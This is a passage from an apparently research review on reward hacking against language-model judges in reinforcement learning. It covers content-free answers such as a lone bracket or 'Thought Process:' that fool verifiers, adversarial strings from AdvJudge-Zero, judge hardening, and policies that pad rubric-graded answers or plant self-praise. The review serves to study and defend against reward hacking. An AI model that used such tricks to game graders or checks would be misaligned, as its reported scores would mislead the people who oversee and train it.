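| MATH | 78.7 | 2.8 | 22.1 | 6.1 |
| AIME | 54.0 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |

In mathematics, removing the question almost eliminated the 72-billion-parameter judge's false positives. This is strong evidence that the question caused them, though it can't show whether the judge was solving the question or only checking that the reference answer looked plausible.

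The exception is NaturalReasoning, where the larger judge still accepted half of the content-free answers when it had no question to solve. Something else must explain those acceptances. The judge may treat the reference as part of the response. The prompt shows the response under the heading "Solution Process" and the reference directly below it, so if the response is just "Solution" and the reference is a long explanation, the two together look like a complete answer. The verifier that accepted "{" made a similar mistake when it attributed the 0.3 in the reference to the policy. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this explanation for the judge's behavior.

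They recommend leaving the question out of the judge's prompt when grading mathematics, but not general reasoning, where the judge often needs it. If the reference is "It doubles" and the policy answers "2", the judge has to know whether the question asked for a growth factor or a number of years. They report only false positives for the prompt without the question, so its effect on recall is unknown.

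Hiding the question has also helped in a different kind of grading, where the judge assesses answers without the source text they were based on. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), removing the question raised such a judge's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to good and bad answers, from 0.645 to 0.790. The paper had predicted a drop of at least 0.10. The question may have led the judge to generate its own answer and grade against that.

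Telling a judge not to solve the question doesn't reliably prevent false positives. The prompt for General-Reasoner's verifier includes that instruction, and the verifier still accepted a blank space on 66.8% of MATH problems. But the prompt also includes a common instruction for solving problems, to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, and this may undo the benefit of the first instruction.

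### Judges that overrule the reference

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that judges rely on their own answers in *Judging Against the Reference*. For questions with known answers, they replaced each reference with a wrong one, such as the name of a different person. They gave 13 judges two answers to each question, one matching the original reference and the other matching the replacement. A judge that follows instructions should accept only the answer that matches the reference in its prompt.

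On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with randomly chosen replacements. Self-solving would produce almost exactly this result. A judge that compares the reference with its own solution would never find a match, so it would reject both answers and be right about one of them. Consistent with this, accuracy fell most on answers that matched the replacement, which judges often rejected.

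Qwen2.5-72B scored 35.1%, lower than if it had rejected every answer. It must have accepted at least 30% of the answers that contradicted the reference it was given. In those cases, it was probably comparing the response with information from its training rather than with the reference.

To test whether the conflict with the judge's knowledge caused the loss of accuracy, Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge answered incorrectly and used its wrong answer as the replacement reference. The loss almost disappeared. Judges also followed the reference more closely on questions about facts that change quickly, where their knowledge is less likely to be reliable. Larger models were no more reliable than smaller ones.

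Newer judges did much better. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four question sets. A version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason at length lost at most 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. This suggests that newer models may be less prone to self-solving, but Lee and colleagues tested them on full-sentence answers, not on blank spaces or colons.

### Written reasoning and voting

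*Generative Verifiers* had shown that a judge without a reference answer becomes more accurate when it writes out its reasoning and averages several checks. Zhao and colleagues tried a similar method on content-free answers. They asked four judges to explain their comparison step by step, sampled five verdicts for each answer and took the majority.

The effect on general questions depended on the judge. On the Multi-subject questions, Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3%, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 9.0% to 34.6%. Both Llama judges improved but still accepted at least 30% of the phrases.

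The results in mathematics are more informative about the cause. This table shows the percentage of content-free answers that judges accepted when they gave a one-word verdict and when they used reasoning and voting.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 81.0 | 54.0 → 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 → 87.6 | 22.1 → 51.6 | 3.9 → 4.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 83.4 → 96.7 | 87.7 → 82.8 | 89.1 → 57.4 |
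| Llama-3-8B | 79.1 → 77.9 | 85.6 → 42.5 | 82.0 → 7.9 |

When the judges wrote out their reasoning, all four accepted the most phrases on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, fewer on MATH and the fewest on AIME. Acceptance fell as the problems got harder, as one would expect if judges use the reasoning to solve the problem. Qwen2.5-7B's acceptance rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6% on GSM8K but hardly changed on AIME, where it can solve few problems.

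When judges give one-word verdicts, the rates don't follow this order. Llama-3-8B accepted about as many phrases on AIME as on GSM8K. So self-solving is a good explanation for judges that reason before their verdicts, but a much weaker one for judges that answer immediately. The collapsed run's judge may have answered immediately, in which case it probably didn't work out the answers before accepting "Thought Process:".

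Lee and colleagues also found that reasoning can make a judge rely more on its own answer. When the replacement references were random, asking GPT-4o to reason increased its accuracy loss on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2 points. When the replacements were plausible, reasoning reduced the loss from 22.0 to 17.8 points. A firm instruction to follow the reference helped in both cases but still left losses of 34.1 and 20.2 points.

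These experiments show that adding "think step by step" to a judge's prompt can make the judge easier to fool. They only prompted existing models to reason, so they don't contradict ByteDance's claim that a grader trained specifically to reason about equivalence is harder to hack.

Majority voting makes errors rarer on questions where the judge is usually right and more common where it is usually wrong. If each verdict has a 70% chance of accepting a phrase and the verdicts are independent, a majority of five accepts it 84% of the time. At 30%, the majority accepts it 16% of the time. Zhao and colleagues sampled the verdicts with little randomness, so their five votes probably differed less than independent ones would.

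Using different models as voters should help more if they make different mistakes. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes. *CARE* (2026) combines scores from 11 to 20 small judges and tries to estimate the biases they share. According to Gupta and Joshi, it neutralized two of the content-free phrases, but nobody has tested it in reinforcement learning.

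### Master-RM

Zhao and colleagues addressed the problem by training a judge on examples of responses with no content. They began with the 160,000 graded answers that Su and colleagues had used to train their 7B verifier. They picked 20,000 of the questions at random, had GPT-4o-mini solve them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. A typical first sentence only describes a plan, such as working out two sets and then finding where they overlap.

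They labeled all 20,000 sentences NO and added them to the original data. None of the sentences matched the ten test phrases. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the combined 180,000 examples to predict the YES or NO labels, and called the two judges Master-RM.

Training data like this is easy to produce because nobody has to grade it. The method assumes that the first sentence of a response never contains the answer, which could occasionally be false for an easy question. If that happened often, the judge would learn to reject correct short answers.

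To check for this, five of the researchers graded 500 ordinary answers, 100 from each dataset, and settled disagreements by majority vote. They could look up facts with a search engine but couldn't use language models. The table shows each judge's agreement with these grades, its accuracy on the *VerifyBench* questions from Yan and colleagues, and the content-free answers it accepted.

| Judge | Content-free answers accepted | Worst case | Agreement with people (kappa) | VerifyBench accuracy |
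|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 | 89.1% |
| Su and colleagues' 7B verifier | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 95.0% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 | 94.5% |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 | 94.2% |

Master-RM-7B agreed with people about as well as Su and colleagues' verifier and GPT-4o did, so the extra examples don't seem to have made it too strict. On the harder version of VerifyBench, it scored 84.4%, compared with 82.5% for Su and colleagues' verifier.

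Su and colleagues' verifier is a good control because it started from the same model as the newer verifier and was trained on the same data, minus the 20,000 truncated solutions. Training on the original data had already reduced the false positive rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, and adding the truncated solutions reduced it to 0.1%. The biggest improvement was on NaturalReasoning, where the rate fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the mathematics datasets, the older verifier had almost no false positives.

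The large benefit from the original data is surprising because its labels came from Qwen2.5-72B, which accepts two-thirds of content-free answers. The small verifier learned to copy the large judge's verdicts without learning to accept such answers, probably because the data consisted mainly of real attempts, which the large judge grades accurately. If the data had come from a policy that had already begun to collapse, it would have included many content-free answers labeled YES, and a verifier trained on it might have learned to accept them.

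Master-RM's training covers phrases that begin a solution. Zhao and colleagues point out that closing phrases, such as a claim to have checked the result, might also fool a judge, and they leave these to future work. They tested Master-RM only on fixed sets of answers and didn't repeat the failed training run with it as the judge, so their results don't establish that it would have prevented the collapse.

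## Hardening judges, and why measured failure rates disagree

*AdvJudge-Zero* provides the most direct evidence on whether retraining a judge on known failures protects it during policy training. The paper retrained a judge to reject answers that had fooled it, then trained policies against both the original and the retrained version.

They collected such answers by automatically searching for short strings that judges accept as correct. They kept to strings that a language model is fairly likely to write, because a policy could produce those by chance during training. Some older search methods produce gibberish that a policy would almost never write.

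### Three measurements of one weakness

In the harshest test, a string replaced the whole answer. Across six general-purpose judges and four question sets, the strings fooled the judge on more than 90% of questions in 22 of the 24 combinations.

That figure counts a question if any string in a large set fools the judge on it. For Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, the set had 936 strings. The top-ranked string fooled the judge on 32.7% of questions, the top 70 together on 71.0%, and all 936 on 99.85%. Across judges and question sets, the median string fooled the judge on 30.3% of questions. A policy that settled on one string would earn reward at about that rate, well below the headline figure.

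A milder test added a string to the end of a wrong answer. The wrong answer was an ordinary sentence containing the reference answer to a different question. At least one string got the wrong answer accepted on 58.1% of questions with Omni-Judge, a mathematics judge built on Llama 3, and on 27.5% with Llama-3.2-3B. The rate was at most 23% for the general-purpose Qwen and Gemma judges, and 0% for Master-RM and for Su and colleagues' 7B verifier. A visible wrong answer probably helps judges reject the response because it conflicts with the reference answer.

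Neither test measures how often a policy would write these strings. For that, the researchers trained policies without showing them any.

### Training against a hardened judge

They hardened Qwen3-30B-A3B, a judge that gives a one-word verdict, by fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers with casual lead-ins, and the rest were strings from the search, ordinary wrong answers, and strings placed inside plausible sentences.

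Before hardening, at least one of the strings found using other model families fooled this judge on 98.3% of questions. After hardening, the rate fell to 0.4%, and the judge still accepted 99.9% of correct answers. The researchers later repeated the search on two other models and kept only the 3,954 new strings. At least one of these fooled the hardened judge on about 10% of questions, so some of the weakness remained.

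Removing special markers and tidying the spacing in answers before the original judge read them did not lower its failure rate, which was 97% with this cleaning and 96% without it. One string of ordinary words fooled the judge on 50% to 87% of questions, depending on the question set.

The training experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, as the policy. Each run used GRPO on 500 problems for 500 steps and produced 8,000 answers. The researchers did ten runs with each judge on each question set and counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers.

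| Result | MATH, original judge | MATH, hardened judge | GSM8K, original judge | GSM8K, hardened judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean false positives per run | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| Median false positives per run | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Accuracy of the policy's answers | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

The means exaggerate the typical improvement because one GSM8K run with the original judge accounts for 5,629 of the roughly 6,650 false positives on that question set. But the medians also fell by more than three quarters, and no run with a hardened judge collapsed.

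Empty outputs made up 88% of the original judge's false positives across the two question sets. The policies had found this exploit by themselves, and the search had not supplied empty outputs as training examples. Hardening still cut the number of empty outputs the judge accepted from 11,594 to 74.

This is good evidence that retraining can protect a judge, since the two versions differed only in the retraining. It doesn't show that the searched strings were necessary, because the retraining data also included ordinary wrong answers and the experiment didn't include a judge retrained on those alone. Su and colleagues' verifier got most of its resistance from ordinary graded answers, so such answers might have been enough here too.

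Hardening also didn't prevent every kind of failure. In two of the ten hardened MATH runs, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 words on average. The judge wasn't giving these short answers false rewards, but the policies had mostly stopped writing full solutions.

All of these experiments are in mathematics, and the main ones use a policy far smaller than those developers normally train. A weak policy makes the test harder in one way, because it gains more from exploits when its real attempts usually fail. It also makes the test easier, because a stronger policy might find subtler exploits.

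Three runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy and the original judge produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives, about as many as a typical run with the small policy. None of the three runs reached the collapse threshold, and on average 85% of the accepted answers were correct.

Some of the remaining false positives may be correct answers. The automatic check looks for the reference answer or an equal number in the policy's text, so it can miss a correct expression in different notation. These misses matter most for the 7B policy, which solves more problems. The researchers didn't train that policy against the hardened judge, so the benefit of hardening for larger policies is untested.

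### Fixing one exploit at a time

A developer who discovers an exploit can block it with a rule. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried this in four training runs by automatically rejecting one kind of fake answer. Before each run, they predicted which kind the policy would exploit instead, and were right in three of the four.

Their predictions came from a quantity they call exposure, the expected number of rewarded fake answers per training step at the start of training:

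exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

If a policy writes 256 answers per step, 2% of them are a lone bracket, and the judge accepts 60% of those, the exposure is about 3.1 accepted brackets per step. In the main experiments, policies exploited a judge in 12 runs. The first pattern they exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. A developer who fixes the pattern with the highest acceptance rate first may therefore leave in place the one a policy is likely to exploit first.

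Exposure predicts only the first exploit. Once that exploit appears in most of the policy's answers, another can replace it if the judge accepts the second one more often and the policy still writes it occasionally. This happened in several runs.

Lyu and colleagues had to make exploitation more likely, because their 1.5-billion-parameter starting policy almost never wrote fake answers. Only 19 of 174,760 responses matched any of their 14 patterns, and no exploitation appeared within 300 steps in control runs. They fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by fake ones.

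In six further runs, fake answers of only two kinds made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data, and exposure again predicted which exploit came first in every run. These experiments are better evidence of which exploit a policy will adopt than of how often exploitation happens when the fine-tuning data contains no fake answers.

They also found exploitation only on hard questions, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On questions it had solved five to seven times, no run led to exploitation, even when a pattern's exposure was as high as 9.4. This fits the large advantage GRPO gives to the only rewarded answer in a group.

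A broader fix worked in one case outside mathematics. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned to fill its tool calls with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model judge and led it to accept wrong results. The researchers added a general check on the style of the output, and the exploit did not return in follow-up runs. They do not report how often it had worked before the change.

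A judge that resists deliberate attacks may still fail in training. According to Gupta and Joshi, one reward model that scores individual reasoning steps resisted attack strings found by gradient-based search, but a policy still learned to exploit it. They also found that researchers have tested most repairs against only one kind of verifier error.

### General-Reasoner's verifier in training

General-Reasoner's verifier looked like one of the safest judges in the static tests in *AdvJudge-Zero*. The share of questions on which at least one string from a large set fooled the verifier was below 4% in every question set. Yet all five runs that used this verifier to train the small policy on MATH collapsed. About half of the 8,000 answers in each run were false positives.

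The policy had learned to leave solutions unfinished. When a response stopped before giving an answer, the verifier supplied one in its own reasoning and accepted the response. This resembles the earlier failure in which a fine-tuned verifier interpreted a lone bracket as the set {0.3}. The static tests missed the problem because they used short strings rather than unfinished solutions.

In the replacement test, at least one string fooled Omni-Judge on more than 96% of questions in each of the three mathematics sets. But training with Omni-Judge didn't collapse, because the policy never started writing the strings that fooled it. Anyone choosing between these two judges by their static scores would have picked the one that failed in training.

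General-Reasoner's verifier had worked well as part of a hybrid in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. That paper trained a larger, 7-billion-parameter policy and had the verifier compare an extracted final answer with the reference. General-Reasoner's own training also used extracted answers, and gave a reward of −0.5 to any response without one. That rule would probably have penalized the unfinished solutions before the verifier could complete them. If so, the lack of such a rule contributed to the collapse along with the weak verifier, though no experiment has compared training with and without it.

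### Why the same judge gets different failure rates

Published failure rates for the same judge can seem contradictory. *From Accuracy to Robustness* reports that Qwen2.5-72B accepts "empty symbols" 0.4% of the time. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the same model accepted a period as the answer to 78.6% of MATH problems. For General-Reasoner's verifier, reported rates on MATH range from zero to 66.8%.

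Some disagreements come from averaging over different strings. For each question, *From Accuracy to Robustness* picked one of several symbols at random, and Qwen2.5-7B accepted the chosen symbol 8.3% of the time. Lyu and colleagues used the same 471 questions but tested only "{", which the same model accepted 69% of the time. If there were six symbols and the judge accepted "{" 69% of the time but never accepted the other five, the average would be 11.5%, close to 8.3%. The prompts may also have differed, but Lyu and colleagues found that a single string's rate can differ from the average for its type by as much as 67 percentage points.

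Averaging also hid a large difference between the two 1.5-billion-parameter verifiers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. The fine-tuned one, which the policy exploited, accepted only slightly more symbols than the untrained one. But when Lyu and colleagues tested the bracket alone, the fine-tuned verifier accepted it 63% of the time and the untrained one 13%. When they trained policies on hard questions, the policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the untrained one in one of three.

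Averaging can't explain the conflict for Qwen2.5-72B, because even if the model accepted only one of the six symbols, an overall rate of 0.4% would mean it accepted that symbol about 2.4% of the time. Different prompts are a much better explanation. *From Accuracy to Robustness* describes a prompt for untrained judges that omits the question and includes an instruction to reject nonsense, while Zhao and colleagues normally included the question.

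Zhao and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation. Removing the question cut this judge's average rate on MATH to 2.8%, which closes nearly all of the gap. The instruction to reject nonsense may account for the rest, but neither paper tests it separately.

Output format doesn't explain the difference. The judges in *From Accuracy to Robustness* wrote out their reasoning, whereas Zhao and colleagues normally had this judge give a one-word verdict. But its failure rate on MATH hardly changed when they had it reason and took a majority vote.

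The disagreement over General-Reasoner's verifier is harder to resolve. The results for punctuation and symbols are fairly consistent. The verifier accepted 5.9% of symbols in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, and between 1.3% and 8.3% of periods, commas and colons on MATH in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The 66.8% rate is for a blank space.

But *AdvJudge-Zero* tested the same ten phrases, including the blank space, and found that none of them worked on MATH. The table compares the two sets of MATH results. The middle column gives Zhao and colleagues' rate for the most effective phrase, and the last column gives the share of questions on which at least one phrase worked in *AdvJudge-Zero*.

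| Judge | Most effective single phrase | At least one of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Master-RM-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Su and colleagues' 7B verifier | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 55.1% |
| Omni-Judge | 49.4% | 0.01% |
| General-Reasoner's verifier | 66.8% | 0.0% |

If the tests were otherwise the same, the last column could never be lower than the middle one. This holds for the first three judges, but the last column is much lower for Omni-Judge and General-Reasoner's verifier.

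The difference in denominators doesn't explain the contradiction. *AdvJudge-Zero* counts only questions on which the judge had correctly rejected an ordinary wrong answer, while Zhao and colleagues count all questions. Judges usually reject ordinary wrong answers, so the restriction should exclude few questions.

A likelier cause is that *AdvJudge-Zero* takes the verdict from the first token the judge generates, comparing the scores for yes and no. That suits the first three judges in the table, which answer immediately. But Omni-Judge's report puts the student's answer before the verdict, and General-Reasoner's verifier writes its reasoning first, so their first tokens might not predict their final decisions.

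The researchers checked that the verdict came first for several general-purpose judges, but not for either of these two. However, in a separate test, General-Reasoner's verifier accepted 99% of correct MATH answers, so the testers could read its verdicts properly at least there. In the same test, inserted text that imitated parts of its prompt fooled it on 32% of MATH questions. Neither paper tests whether the reading method caused the disagreement, but the collapse of all five training runs is a good reason not to rely on the near-zero rates.

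### Output format or training data

*From Accuracy to Robustness* recommends discriminative verifiers, which give a verdict without written reasoning. Its main evidence was one successful training run with xVerify. Lyu and colleagues have since added six runs with a smaller version of xVerify, using policies that already wrote fake answers. None of the policies exploited it, and in static tests it accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 0.4% of questions.

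However, xVerify had also been fine-tuned on a varied collection of graded answers, so either its format or its training could explain its resistance. Leaving out written reasoning isn't enough on its own, because judges without such training still failed when they gave immediate verdicts. Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B answered with a single word in Zhao and colleagues' main tests and still accepted most content-free answers. The unhardened Qwen3-30B judge in *AdvJudge-Zero* also answered immediately, and half of its MATH runs collapsed.

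Training made a large difference even when the output format stayed the same. Su and colleagues' verifier gives one-word verdicts, like the Qwen2.5-7B model it was trained from, but accepts far fewer content-free phrases. Hardening Qwen3-30B also changed its training data but not its output format, and the collapses stopped.

Training on labeled answers hasn't reliably protected judges that write reasoning, though. Fine-tuning made the 1.5B verifier in *From Accuracy to Robustness* easier to fool, and General-Reasoner's verifier failed despite being trained on Gemini's verdicts. The 1.5B verifier's training data may have been too narrow, since all the answers came from one strong model, while xVerify learned from the answers of many models. None of these papers tests how much the written reasoning contributed, which would require training the same model on the same graded answers with and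 without written reasoning, then training policies against each version.

When a judge is retrained on wrong answers, the choice of answers can matter more than their number. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, strings found on other model families fooled Omni-Judge on 30.4% of questions before retraining. Retraining with ten strings chosen to represent different tricks reduced this to 4.0%. Using the ten strings that had worked on the most questions instead raised it to 98.2%, and using 50 strings, most of them from just two types, raised it to 99.9%. These tests used fixed strings. They don't show whether retraining helps while a policy is being trained against the judge, because the policy never learned to exploit Omni-Judge even before retraining.

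Newer general-purpose models may need less of this training. Lyu and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026. It wasn't trained as a verifier, yet it rejected nearly all the fake answers, though it was still vulnerable to one of the 14 strings.

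## How trained models exploit rubric judges

A policy can exploit a rubric judge while still writing long, relevant answers. Exploits that work on judges with a reference answer are often obvious, because an output such as a lone bracket or "Thought process:" contains no answer. But a rubric can have thirty or more criteria, and the policy can gain undeserved credit on a few of them at a time.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways that grading with a rubric goes wrong. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, an error that a more accurate judge would avoid. But even a judge that marks every criterion correctly may reward a worse answer, because the rubric leaves out what makes that answer bad.

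### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using rubrics from RubricHub. In each field, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong judge, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers to 300 test questions against the same rubrics, but had no influence on training.

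Every 25 steps, they looked at which criteria the training judge had started to credit since the last check, and how many of those the panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 5. The exploitation rate is then 5/10, or 50%. A criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel model accepts it, so the measure is conservative.

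| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In the medical run with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the judge's scores kept rising, but the panel's score rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450. By the end of the run, about two thirds of the new credit from the weak judge was for criteria the policy hadn't met.

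The exploitation rate can also rise because the policy runs out of real improvements to make. If a judge gives ten undeserved new credits at every check, the rate is 40% when it also gives 15 deserved ones and 67% when it gives only five. So the rise alone doesn't prove that the policy was getting better at fooling the judge.

HealthBench scores, graded by GPT-4.1, are better evidence that training had started to do harm. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed close to that.

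Larger policies exploited the weak judge just as much. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although these policies earned higher scores from the panel.

A static evaluation would have made the two judges look fairly similar. On medical answers marked by experts, GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, had a macro F1 of 0.763, and gpt-oss-120b had 0.802, about the same as the panel models. GPT-4o-mini's leniency was clearer on science answers, where it wrongly credited 19.8% of all criteria, judged by the panel's majority vote, versus 5.5% for gpt-oss-120b. Mahmoud and colleagues did only one run per setting, but the difference between the judges appeared in both fields.

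### Three kinds of marking error

The four runs produced 53,447 undeserved credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the judge's and the panel's explanations and described in one sentence why the judge was wrong. The researchers grouped these descriptions into three kinds of error.

The table illustrates them with one criterion from the medical data, which requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy and that this dilutes the blood. The example answers are invented.

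| Error | Share of cases | Answer that wrongly gets credit | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | "Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass." | The effect on the blood |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | "Mild anemia is normal in pregnancy because the blood is diluted." | The comparison of plasma and red cells |
| Matching the topic too loosely | 29.4% | "Blood volume rises during pregnancy." | The specific claim |

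The judge already had instructions to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it. Having judges mark one criterion at a time didn't help much either, changing their agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 points.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from the difficulty of rubric grading in general. The similarity might also partly reflect the sorting method, since the same two models described and classified all the cases.

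All three errors favor a policy that mentions many things briefly. A loose reference to a topic takes fewer words than a precise claim and can earn the same credit from a lenient judge.

### What the rubric leaves out

To study the rubric separately from the judge's mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues used the medical run with the strong judge. The panel of models compared the trained and original models' answers to 500 questions. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

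The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, at an average of 5,778 characters compared with 2,086. Only completeness improved.

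The judges' instructions probably account for some of this. They required judges to score an answer that listed many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter one that was fully accurate. The scale for factual correctness was also based on the number of errors, so a longer answer would tend to score lower even if the same share of its claims were wrong. No physicians compared the two sets of answers, so it's unclear how strongly people would prefer the original.

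Judges without a rubric also preferred the original model on HealthBench questions, but by a much smaller margin. They chose it on 57% of the questions where both ways of judging produced a majority winner, even though the trained model's benchmark score rose from 21.2% to 30.8%.

Training with the weak judge lowered ratings more than training with the strong one. When GPT-5.4 was the only evaluator, the overall rating without a rubric fell in medicine by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31.

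### Why longer answers score well

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is an imbalance in what rubrics reward. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a warning or a particular style. Only 8.6% went to being correct or avoiding something undesirable, and the rest didn't fit either group.

It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer could go wrong. A rubric can require three symptoms of a disease, but its author can't anticipate every false statement a policy might make about them.

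Rubric scoring can reward a policy for adding text that may be wrong. In one set of rubrics, criteria that check factual correctness had 3.6% of the weight. Suppose an extra paragraph meets a criterion worth 5% of a typical rubric, but contains an error that fails all the correctness criteria. The score still rises by 1.4 percentage points. Further errors don't lower the score, because the answer has already lost all the points for correctness.

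During training, the share of inclusion criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. The share of correctness and avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

Among answers to the same question, those that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). But the share of claims that were incorrect was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.01). The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

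All of this evidence is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train another policy on rubrics with a different balance to test whether the imbalance causes the problem. They suggest doing that, or adding criteria that penalize specific faults.

Negative criteria lowered the policy's HealthBench score in the *RubricHub* experiments, which may mean that penalties are hard to get right. But HealthBench gives 76.1% of its weight to including content, so a policy that learned to leave out doubtful claims could lose points even if its answers improved.

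### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

A panel of three leading models is expensive to run throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy and the rubric.

At each check, they show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each test question. They then calculate how likely the policy would have been to write those same answers with and without the rubric in its prompt:

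gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

The gap is normally negative, because answers written with the rubric visible are less likely without it. If the average is −1.3 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.4. As the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric, the gap moves toward zero. If the gap stops shrinking, the policy has probably stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria, even if the judge's scores are still rising.

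In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and reached its best point within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising until the end or nearly so, and so did not show when the panel's scores had peaked.

The signal works because even the original model can follow a rubric when given one. In medicine, the panel scored the original model's answers at 0.75 when the model was given the rubric and 0.25 when it wasn't. The policy trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without the rubric.

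Knowing when to stop training has limited value, though. In the medical runs with the weak judge, checkpoints chosen by training reward scored between 0.45 and 1.81 percentage points lower on panel reward than those chosen by the panel's score. Checkpoints chosen by the gap scored at most 0.13 points lower. Stopping the 7-billion-parameter run at its HealthBench peak would still have left it 2.6 points behind the best result with the strong judge.

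The gap also can't be used to detect what a rubric omits, because its target is answers written to satisfy that rubric. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training it is hard to tell which of a judge's preferences a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a known bias to the reward. Their environment, called CHERRL, uses one judge for quality and another that looks for a particular feature:

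reward = quality score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

Because the two parts are separate, the researchers can see when the policy starts optimizing for the bonus. They tested bonuses for four features: certain words, kind or reassuring phrases, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed three-part format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on two question sets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for health.

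The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. In one, it filled its answers with the word "empower". It didn't exploit the bonus for tone on VerInstruct or for format on HealthBench, perhaps because those features were too rare in its answers.

The table covers the six runs. The odds ratio comes from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. The final score is from IFBench, an instruction-following test, for the VerInstruct runs and from HealthBench for the others.

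| Questions | Bonus for | Odds ratio | Step when exploitation began | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Kind tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

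Training with the quality judge alone, without a bonus, gave scores of 33.3 on IFBench and 47.4 on HealthBench. All six policies trained with a bonus ended up with lower scores. Self-praise lowered scores the most on both sets of questions, even though it took the longest to appear.

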